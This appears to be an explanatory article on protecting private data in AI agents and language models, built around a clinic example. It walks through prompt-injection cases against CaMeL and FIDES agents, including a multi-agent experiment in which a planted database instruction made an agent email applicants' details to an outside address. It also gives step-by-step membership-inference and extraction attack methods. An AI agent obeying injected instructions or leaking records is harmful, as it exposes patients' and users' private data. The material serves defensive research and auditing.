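Adding, deleting or rewriting documents that the recipients may not read therefore doesn't change the probability of any answer. Filtered search has this property because the model receives only the question and documents from D_U, so two stores with the same D_U give it the same input. The search index must also rank documents using only D_U. Many keyword search engines give more weight to words that are rarer in the whole collection, which can reveal a little about hidden documents.

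The equation looks like differential privacy with ε and δ both set to 0, but it compares only stores that differ solely in documents the recipients are not allowed to read. Ruth's own record can therefore determine the answer she gets. Adding a recipient can only shrink D_U. If Ruth copies her employer on an email thread, the assistant's replies may draw only on documents that both are allowed to read.

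### Whose rights the assistant uses

The proof assumes that the software has identified U, but in practice it often hasn't. Many agents connect to databases through a service account, a login that belongs to the program. When Ruth calls, the database receives a request from "scheduling assistant". If the clinic gave that account access to every chart so that it could serve any caller, the database will approve a search for anybody's record, and whether a caller hears about a neighbor's illness will depend on what the model does.

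This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad access rights on behalf of someone who lacks those rights. The access log shows no violation because the assistant was allowed to open each record.

Alternatively, the assistant can act with the caller's rights. Once the clinic has checked that the caller is Ruth, its software issues a credential that opens only Ruth's records and expires after the call. A mistake by the model, or an injected instruction, can then reach only those records. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend limiting access to what the task at hand requires, because agents often have broader permissions than any one task needs. But a neurologist may be able to read thousands of charts, and an agent that uses the neurologist's rights while reading outside email could still misuse all of that access.

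When access control works, it guarantees that a running agent cannot leak a record it never fetched. The guarantee covers answers, tool calls, messages, memory and logs, as long as no copy of the record is already in the model's weights or in notes from an earlier session.

The guarantee ends once the assistant fetches the record. The assistant needs some of Ruth's chart to book the right kind of visit, but access control doesn't stop it from then writing "epilepsy review" in the other company's calendar.

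### Labels that travel with the data

In information-flow control, each label follows its data as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether the data is trusted, meaning no outsider could have tampered with it.

When software combines two values, the label on the result keeps the restrictions of both, on who may read it and on whether it is trusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. The summary is trusted only if both documents are.

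The software then checks each tool call against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.
- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it.

The first rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. An attacker might still get the assistant to email Ruth's diagnosis to her neurologist at a strange hour, but not to the attacker.

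Some useful flows break the rules, so these systems also need a way to release data deliberately. Declassification lets more people read a value, and endorsement marks an untrusted value as trusted. For example, Ruth might ask the clinic to confirm to her employer that she has an appointment on Tuesday. The clinic could declassify the date and leave all other labels unchanged.

Labels are awkward to use with language models because a model can draw on anything in its context, and there is no fully reliable way to tell which parts influenced a given sentence. The cautious approach is to give every output the combined label of the whole context. But once Ruth's chart is in the context, the assistant may not send the calendar company anything it writes, even text unrelated to the chart. If the assistant has also read an outside email, the integrity rule stops it from sending any email.

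Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping most private and untrusted data away from the model that makes decisions. Both use what *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and can call tools, while a second, quarantined model reads risky text and has no tools.

### CaMeL, which writes the whole plan first

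Debenedetti and other researchers published CaMeL in a Google DeepMind paper. Willison, who had proposed the dual-LLM pattern two years earlier, explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to email Ruth a confirmation. The planning model receives the request but none of the clinic's data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps such as "get the chart", "find the appointment", "draft a message" and "send it". CaMeL's interpreter runs the program line by line and stores what each tool returns in a variable whose contents are hidden from the planning model. If a step involves reading or writing free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its reply in another variable.

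The interpreter also records which values came from which. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, CaMeL tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against that tool's policy. If the address for a message came from an untrusted email, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

Because CaMeL's plan is fixed, the agent can take only the steps in that plan, which is based on the user's request and other trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Text in an email can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new step.

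A fixed plan does not by itself protect data. Willison quotes an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. Willison's original pattern had this flaw, and CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to fix it.

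The design also helps limit how much the model's host receives, which access control does not address. CaMeL's planning model gets only the request, so it can run on a cloud company's computers without exposing Ruth's chart. The quarantined model's work is easier, so it could be small enough for the clinic to run itself.

### FIDES, which plans one step at a time

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one action, gets the result and then chooses the next, as most agents do. FIDES differs from those agents in how much of each result the planner sees.

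When a tool returns data, the software compares the data's label with the label of the planner's context. If adding the data would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, it adds the data to the context. With an incoming email, the planner might receive the date but only a variable name in place of the message text. The planner can still pass the text to a tool by using that name. Just before the call, the software replaces the name with the text and checks the text's label.

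Sometimes the planner needs information from a message, such as whether Ruth has asked to reschedule. It can have the quarantined model read her email and reply in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and then inspect the reply. FIDES adds the format to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text, because an attacker can influence only one bit.

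Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any given sequence of tool calls, secret data can't affect what the agent writes to public places, but the choice of sequence can still depend on a secret. Suppose the assistant learns from Ruth's chart that she can't drive, so it sends her appointment time to a patient-transport service. The service may be allowed to read the time, but the contact itself reveals something about her health. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

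*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The theorem compares two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see. If the program always finishes, the observer sees the same distribution of results in both runs. If it sometimes stops early, the results can differ, but only within a limit set by how often that happens. The proof, which has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers agents that write and run their own code and attackers who choose all the untrusted inputs.

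In such a language, the call to the transport service would inherit the label of Ruth's chart, and the tool's policy could block it. The clinic would have to explicitly approve the release if it wanted the assistant to make such calls.

### Ruth's confirmation email

Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to book Ruth's follow-up and email her the details. Ruth, her neurologist and the front desk may read her chart. The same three and the calendar company may read the list of open slots. Under the confidentiality rule, the steps would go like this:

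| Step | Permitted readers of the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Ruth's chart | Ruth, neurologist, front desk | Software stores it in a variable |
| Find a slot on Tuesday at 10 | Ruth, neurologist, front desk, calendar company | Software stores it in a variable |
| Have the quarantined model draft a message from both | Ruth, neurologist, front desk | Software stores it in a variable |
| Use the draft as the title of the calendar entry | Ruth, neurologist, front desk | Blocked, because the calendar company may not read it |
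| Create an entry with the slot and the title "Follow-up" | Ruth, neurologist, front desk, calendar company | Allowed |
| Email the draft to Ruth | Ruth, neurologist, front desk | Allowed |
| Email the draft to Ruth's employer | Ruth, neurologist, front desk | Blocked |

The label depends on the draft's origin, not its wording. The software would block the draft as a calendar title even if it said only "See you on Tuesday", because the quarantined model had the chart when writing it. The planner could avoid this by giving the quarantined model only the slot.

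The integrity rule applies to the recipient's address. If Ruth's address comes from the clinic's own database, it counts as trusted. If it comes from an incoming email that says she has a new address, FIDES can refuse to use it, and CaMeL can prompt the receptionist to confirm it. But the software also needs a correct record of whose address it is. If someone has already entered an attacker's address under Ruth's name in the database, the email will pass both rules.

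### Wrong labels and unchecked steps

These guarantees depend on labels that someone has to choose. FIDES treats the user's request as public by default, although developers can change this. If the receptionist types "book Ruth Hale's epilepsy follow-up", the planner could copy "epilepsy" into the calendar title, and the software would allow it.

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, came without labels. For emails, they could treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A clinic could not use this method because it does not know which fields future attacks will use.

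CaMeL also needs a policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's guarantees are only as good as these separately written policies. Willison worries about leaving users to write these policies, and about approval requests so frequent that people start to click yes without reading.

Labels can also disappear when data moves between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one read a database, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The plans of the database agent and the coordinator did not change. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The messaging agent then added a step to its plan and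 emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The agents in this experiment had no data policies. A rule limiting who could read the data would have helped only if the labels had reached the messaging agent along with the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached to the data.

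*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss inside a single agent, where a value loses its markers once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. FIDES compensates by labeling the whole conversation, which is why it is designed to keep restricted data out of the conversation as far as possible.

Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with a flag that is labeled public and set to "true", and changes it to "false" only if a patient does not have epilepsy. For a patient with epilepsy, the line that changes the flag never runs. CaMeL updates the flag's label only when that line runs, so the flag stays labeled public even though its value reveals the diagnosis.

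The other gap is that CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that restarts a failed program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the size of network messages from their model of FIDES, so their proof doesn't cover someone who watches the clinic's connection.

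### Permitted answers that reveal more together

Even with correct labels and complete tracking, people can infer private information by combining answers they were allowed to receive. Suppose the clinic gives an insurer a monthly count of patients with epilepsy. The count depends on every chart, so the clinic writes a rule that declassifies it. If the count rises by one in a month when the insurer knows that Ruth was the only new patient, the two counts together reveal her diagnosis, although each release followed the rule. Differential privacy would limit what the counts reveal about her.

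FIDES's format labels have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues order formats by how much information they can carry, and combining two labels keeps the larger format. Twenty yes-or-no answers therefore get the same label as one, although together they can distinguish about a million possibilities. A policy could take earlier releases into account, and Costa and colleagues say that recording an agent's past actions for this purpose would be easy, but someone would still have to work out which combinations are dangerous.

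This matters for a prominent claim by Lahjouji and Colaco. Their survey, from June 2026, compares nine kinds of protection against six kinds of leak:

- private data in the final answer
- private data in intermediate steps
- details of how a database is organized
- facts that someone can infer from an answer
- facts that emerge from combining several answers
- violations of policy or consent

The survey rates each protection as a primary remedy, a partial remedy or no remedy. The table lists the leaks for which the survey rates a protection as no remedy.

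| Protection | Leaks it does not address, according to the survey | Maturity for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Inference, combination | Mature |
| Information-flow control | None | Emerging |
| Run-time checks on actions | Database details, inference | Emerging |
| Redaction and other changes to the data | None | Mature |
| Differential privacy and related methods | Final answer, intermediate steps, database details, policy | Emerging |
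| Confidential retrieval (encryption and secure hardware) | Final answer, combination, policy | Emerging |
| Teaching models to judge what is appropriate | Intermediate steps, database details | Emerging |
| Human oversight | Database details | Early |
| Auditing | None | Mature |

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that only information-flow control covers both leakage through combination and "cross-session inference leakage". They recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced protection.

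The word "only" is too strong, because the survey gives five other protections, including differential privacy, at least partial credit for both inference and combination. The claim can be true only if "covers" means "is a primary remedy for". The survey also defines leakage that builds up across sessions as a form of combination elsewhere, so the claim seems to list one problem under two names.

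Information-flow control helps protect data that passes through several steps or sessions. In SPA, Girrens and Wang store each result with its label. In a later session, the planner receives a description of the result but not its contents, and the original label still applies when the agent uses the contents. If the clinic's assistant has stored "Hale, R.: epilepsy, prefers mornings", the label could stop it from showing the note to another patient months later. However, strict integrity checks also block many legitimate tasks.

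But a label that stays with the data doesn't protect against the insurer's two counts, because no label was lost and the insurer was allowed to read both numbers. Neither CaMeL nor FIDES comes with a proof of a limit on what someone can infer from a series of permitted answers. Lahjouji and Colaco list combining different protections into one guarantee as an unsolved problem. Their recommendation is still reasonable for a clinic that mainly worries about an assistant copying charts into the wrong places. If the clinic publishes statistics, it also needs differential privacy.

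### Why neither protects what is in the weights

The survey's map also leaves out most leakage from the model itself, because it covers data that agents read from outside stores. Access control and information-flow control miss most of this leakage too. Access control checks requests to a database, but a model uses the same weights to answer every user, whatever their access rights.

FIDES attaches labels to data when tools read it, and treats the model as trusted and public. Suppose the clinic's fine-tuned model has memorized Ruth's old visit note and writes "epilepsy" in a calendar title. No tool fetched the word, so it has no restrictive label, and FIDES lets it through.

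Fine-tuning causes this problem because it discards permissions. Each visit note had its own list of permitted readers, but training adjusts one set of weights using all the notes. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Permissioned LLMs* that an organization's access controls "can completely break down" when such a model serves people with different access rights.

The clinic could give the whole model the strictest label found in the fine-tuning set. As Wutschitz and colleagues observe, only people with access to the entire set could then safely use the model. Ruth may read her own notes but no one else's, so neither she nor any other patient could receive anything the model wrote. Letting more people use the model amounts to declassifying the notes. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest that training with differential privacy could justify this if the clinic considers the ε small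 enough.

The clinic could also train a separate model for each group of people with the same access rights. This satisfies noninterference, because a group's model never trains on anything the group isn't allowed to read. But the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of users, so ten users can form 1,023 groups. The clinic would also have to retrain models whenever someone's rights changed.

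Adapters can do this with fewer resources. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software adds to a shared base model. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate adapter for each set of documents with its own permissions. For each question, the software selects the relevant adapters that the user has permission to use, then merges their responses. The guarantee resembles the one for filtered search, because an adapter that the software never loads can't affect the answer. The guarantee holds only if the base model wasn't trained on the restricted documents and a separate check confirms that each document went into the right adapter.

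*AdapterSwap* (2024) tested an early version of the idea on web text, treating each website domain as a separate permission group. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. With Llama 2, perplexity was 2.4 when the system could use the adapter for the right domain and 15.2 when it couldn't. Jayaraman and colleagues propose a similar measure called access advantage, with one version based on membership inference and the other on how useful the model's answers are. A large gap shows that permission makes a difference, but it doesn't prove that a person without permission learns nothing. Proving that depends on how the system keeps the adapters apart.

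*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on the raw data and others on masked or noisy versions, and a gate chooses between them for each request. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to do without adapters by steering the internal activity of one shared model according to the user's permissions. The paper calls it nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities. Steering may make a model less likely to disclose Ruth's note, but the note's influence remains in the weights.

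Wutschitz and colleagues favor keeping private documents out of the model's weights and retrieving them with the user's access rights. They tested this by giving GPT-3 the first tenth of each of 50 scientific abstracts and measuring how well it predicted the rest. On Elsevier articles, perplexity was 10.6 for the public model and 10.4 for a model fine-tuned on every article. It was 8.5 for models fine-tuned only on documents that the abstract's authors could read, and 8.4 for the public model with filtered search over the same documents. Those documents included the article that the abstract came from, which made the task easier than most office work. But filtered search did at least as well as personal models in this test, and with filtered search, changing permissions requires only a new label.

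If the clinic does use adapters, they protect Ruth only from people outside the permission group. All the front desk staff might share an adapter trained on thousands of visit notes, and any receptionist could then try to extract her old note from it.

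## Membership inference experiments on trained models

Before trying to extract Ruth Hale's old visit note from the clinic's fine-tuned model, an attacker could use membership inference to check whether the note was in the training set. This test requires a copy of the note, so the attacker learns nothing new about its contents even if the attack succeeds.

Membership can still be sensitive in itself. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) counts reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset as a privacy violation. Suppose the clinic had fine-tuned its model only on the records of patients in an epilepsy registry. Someone who had Ruth's note about a sprained ankle, and could show that it was in the training set, would learn that she has epilepsy. But if the clinic trained on notes from all its patients, membership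 would reveal only that Ruth had been a patient there, which her employer may already know. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces membership inference to Homer and colleagues, who showed that published genomic statistics could reveal whether a specific person's genome was in the database behind them.

### The membership game

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to choose either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker, who can query the model and collect similar data, has to guess which kind of record it is. Random guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who does reliably better must be getting information from the model, as long as the two kinds of record don't differ in some other way.

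The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on records in the training set, so the attacker guesses that records with a low loss are members. But some records are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. A note that reads "flu shot given, no reaction" has a low loss in almost any clinical model, while Ruth's unusual seizure history may have a high loss even after training. When Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on an image classifier, it was right about 60 percent of the time. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 percent of the time.

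### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, takes into account how hard each record is to predict. To test Ruth's note, an attacker would follow these steps:

1. Collect similar visit notes and train many reference models on random samples of them, with Ruth's note in half of the samples.
2. Measure each reference model's loss on Ruth's note.
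3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models trained with the note, and another to the losses from models trained without it.
4. Measure the clinic's model's loss on the note, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
5. Guess that the note is a member if this ratio is above a threshold, which the attacker sets high enough that few non-members pass.

Suppose the loss on Ruth's note averages 2.8 in models trained with it and 3.0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A loss of 2.75 from the clinic's model is then about 20 times as likely if the model was trained with the note as if it was trained without it. The flu-shot note might have a much lower loss of 1.0, but if its loss averages 1.0 in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing.

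The attack takes a lot of computation because it requires training many reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their experiments, although the same models can test every record in the pool, since each record is in half of the training samples. The researchers also tested a version that takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the record being tested, so the attacker can train them all before choosing a target. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models.

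### Why researchers look at low false positive rates

Many papers summarize an attack with its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More than half of that area comes from false positive rates above 50 percent, where being flagged as a member is very weak evidence of membership.

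Average accuracy can hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that have the same average accuracy, though only the first exposes anyone. The first determines membership with certainty for 0.1 percent of people and guesses for everyone else. The second is right about any given person 50.05 percent of the time.

Attacks with similar accuracy can perform very differently at low false positive rates. On one set of image classifiers, the simple loss attack had an accuracy of 59.4 percent and LiRA had 63.8 percent. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA identified 8.4 percent of the members, while the loss attack identified essentially none.

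### Benchmarks that mixed up membership and date

Many of the tests in which membership inference attacks on large language models seemed to work well, with AUCs of about 0.8, were flawed. Researchers rarely had a random sample of text that a developer had held back from training, so they used dates to separate members from non-members. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and wording, whatever the model trained on. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a test in which other researchers trained a classifier on word counts alone. Without any access to the language model, the classifier found 94.7 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, far better than the best published attack on WikiMIA.

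Removing duplicates can cause a similar problem. If developers deduplicate the training set but treat the held-out set differently, the two sets no longer come from the same distribution. On some splits of another benchmark, a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training, then used text from before that point as the member set and text from after it as the non-member set. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets should look alike, and word-count classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513.

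None of those six attacks involves training reference models, so the result could mean that pre-trained models leak almost nothing about membership or that the attacks were too weak to detect the leakage.

### Strong attacks on pre-trained models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) settled this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples of web text, the largest of which had over 20 billion tokens. Each test used 128 reference models, and each candidate record had a 50% chance of being in a given model's training set.

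The attacks identified training data better than chance, but only weakly. When each model made one pass over an amount of text scaled to its size, AUC was highest for the 85-million-parameter model, at 0.699, and only 0.553 for the largest. When the amount of text was fixed, larger models leaked more. Repetition also increased leakage. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. Because few attackers could train this many reference models, Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that use fewer resources.

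The researchers also tested whether the records easiest to identify as training data were easy to recover. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA scored highest against a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, while guessing would have found about 500. But given the first 50 tokens of a record, the model had almost no chance of producing the next 50. Even for the easiest member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. So in this experiment, an attacker could detect that a model had trained on a passage even when the model was very unlikely to repeat it.

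In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open, downloadable model from the Allen Institute for AI. They made 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training data. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents, gave them a nearly perfect reference, which no real attacker would have.

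Documents inserted once into the training data were hard to identify. The main attack had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Setting a separate threshold for each source, such as Wikipedia or arXiv, raised this to 16.5 percent. For repeated papers, the attack began to find most members somewhere between four and eight copies.

The experiment also shows why a good reference matters. Training on some arXiv papers made the new model better at predicting other arXiv papers outside its training set. This gain was larger than the extra gain from including a paper in the training set. An attacker who only checked whether the model had improved on a paper would wrongly conclude that it had trained on many of these outside papers.

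Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting the training at the usual 5 percent significance level. A hospital that suspected a company of training on its records might therefore be able to prove it, even if it could not prove that any particular patient's record was included. The hospital would need similar records that it knew the company had not used, and a closely matched reference model. Fine-tuning the model into a chatbot would not hide much, since 89 percent of the average effect remained after the institute's full fine-tuning recipe.

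### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are easier targets, partly because their training sets are smaller. The attacker can also often download the base model, which makes a good reference because it lacks only the fine-tuning.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) describes an attack that needs no reference model beyond the base model. The attacker runs a clinical note through both the base model and the fine-tuned model and records the probability each gives to every actual next token. The attacker then picks the 20 to 30 tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave the lowest probability. The note's score is the share of those tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability than the base model did. Both models can predict "history" after "patient has a", so that word reveals little. A higher probability for an odd drug name or an unusual date is better evidence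 that the fine-tuned model was trained on the note.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 79,000 synthetic clinical notes for one epoch. A membership inference attack then identified 12.42 percent of the training notes at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The attack needs token probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide. Results vary a lot between datasets. With a smaller Llama model, the attack identified 8.2 percent of the training notes in the same collection and 42.5 percent in another collection of clinical notes about a fifth of the size.

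In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), an attack on a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on healthcare data identified 17.2 percent of the members at the same false positive rate. A word-count classifier identified 0.8 percent, about as many as guessing would, so differences in wording between members and non-members probably don't explain the result. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025) found "limited but measurable" leakage from models fine-tuned on electronic health records.

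### How many flagged notes are really members

A false positive rate of 1 percent sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the candidates are members to begin with. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the formula, where π is the share of candidates that are members:

share of flagged records that are members = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

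TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to the result for Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 candidate notes.

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged notes that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 621 | 50 | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 124 | 90 | 58.0% |
| 100 | 12 | 99 | 11.1% |

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. If an insurer tested notes from patients all over the city, the mix would be closer to the last row, where eight out of nine accusations are wrong.

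Real attackers also struggle to hit a target false positive rate, because they must set the threshold using their own reference models. In one of Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on image classifiers, the attacker aimed for a rate of 0.001 percent and got 0.033 percent on average. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the training, the attack flagged a very different set of records. They conclude that people whose records an attack flags often have plausible deniability.

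That is some comfort to Ruth, but the base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. If her employer knows that she visited the clinic during the years the notes cover, the chance that her note was in the training set may be well over half before any attack. An attacker who only wants a list of people to investigate may also accept one that is 11 percent correct, since that is 11 times better than picking at random.

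### Leakage through distillation

A clinic might hope to avoid these attacks by never training its model directly on the sensitive text. It could use distillation instead, in which a teacher model guides the training of a student model. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the student gets only a question and writes its own answer. The teacher also gets a reference answer and, at each point in the student's answer, supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For example, the student might get a description of Ruth's symptoms, while the teacher also gets her neurologist's confidential comments.

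The student model still leaks membership. The usual attacks test for a low loss on the reference answer, and they detect little of this leakage because the student was never trained to reproduce that answer. Lu and colleagues sample eight new answers from the student for each candidate question. They compare the student's token probabilities with those of eight reference models trained without that question, and give most weight to tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than all eight reference models do.

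Across 15 student models trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the attack had an average AUC of 0.875. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it did best on a student trained on medical questions, finding 74 percent of the members. A version that uses only the text of the model's replies, without probabilities, found 38.9 percent for the same student. These figures are less exact than they look, because each test had only 512 non-members and a 1 percent rate means about five false alarms. The attacker already had the question and the reference answer, so the attack again detects membership and does not offer a way to read the neurologist's comments.

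Differential privacy stopped the attack but also removed most of the benefit of training. With ε at about 8, the attack on that student model found 2.3 percent of the members, and the model's improvement on a medical exam fell from 4 percentage points to 0.04.

### Using attacks to audit differential privacy

Membership attacks can also test whether software keeps a promise of differential privacy. The promise limits the true positive rate to e^ε × FPR + δ, so an attack that finds more members than this proves that ε must be larger. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) rearranges the limit as

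ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

For the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, with a negligible δ, this gives about 2.5. That model had no privacy guarantee, but if its developer had claimed ε = 2 for each note, the attack would be strong evidence against the claim, because 12.42 percent is well above the 7.4 percent limit for ε = 2.

An auditor measures these rates from a limited number of trials, so the cautious approach is to use the low end of the likely range for true positives and the high end for false positives in the formula. This makes large values of ε hard to demonstrate. Even if an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials with a record and 1,000 without it, the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least about 5.8, using 95 percent confidence for each rate.

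Early audits trained a new model for every trial, which is impractical for a large language model. Later audits plant many independent canaries (made-up records) in a single training run and combine the attacker's guesses about all of them, as *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) explains. The canaries should be easy for the model to memorize, which makes the test harder to pass. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) has the pre-trained model write the canaries and finds that the same model then tends to memorize them more easily during fine-tuning.

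Audits are useful because code can have bugs even when the proof behind it is correct. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses them to check differential privacy libraries. But an audit can only show that ε is at least a certain size. When Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with a nominal ε of 100, which provides almost no privacy guarantee, the AUC of their attack fell from 0.731 to 0.496. An audit based on that attack would have found no leakage, though a stronger attack might still have found some.

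## Extraction experiments on trained models

Extraction is a bigger threat to Ruth Hale than membership inference, because it could reveal her old visit note to someone who has never seen it.

### The standard test

The usual extraction test uses a 100-token passage from the training set. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens and has it write the next 50, taking the most likely token at each step. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the real next 50 tokens exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this the most common method in both research and companies' reports on new models.

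Taking the most likely token every time produces only one continuation, whereas chatbots normally choose at random among likely tokens. The probabilistic version of the test therefore calculates the chance that the model would write the exact continuation:

p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The software runs the original passage through the model once and reads off the probability of each token, so it doesn't have to generate any text.

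Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, an older open model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so the passage failed the standard test. But the exact continuation had a probability of p = 0.143, so the model would write it about once in seven tries. The chance of getting it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which passes 95 percent at n = 20.

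Near copies add to the risk. In the same example, the exact continuation and two near copies had a combined probability of 0.358. Checking every near copy is impossible, because changing at most two of the 50 tokens allows more than a trillion variants. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues search only among the most probable ones, which gives a lower limit on the risk. They tested Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a larger version of the Allen Institute's open model, and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. They found that 1.42 percent of the passages were extractable as exact copies, and 2.57 percent when near copies also counted.

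### When a match is evidence of memorization

A chatbot can repeat a sentence from its prompt whether or not it trained on that sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that many published tests have a subtler form of this problem. One earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given text, and treated success as a sign of memorization. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that it also worked on something a basketball player said long after the model's training had ended.

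Some researchers recommend also running every extraction test on similar text that the model can't have trained on. The model's success rate on that text shows how often it can produce a passage because the passage is predictable. They tried this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training set and 5,000 from later articles. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the later ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent.

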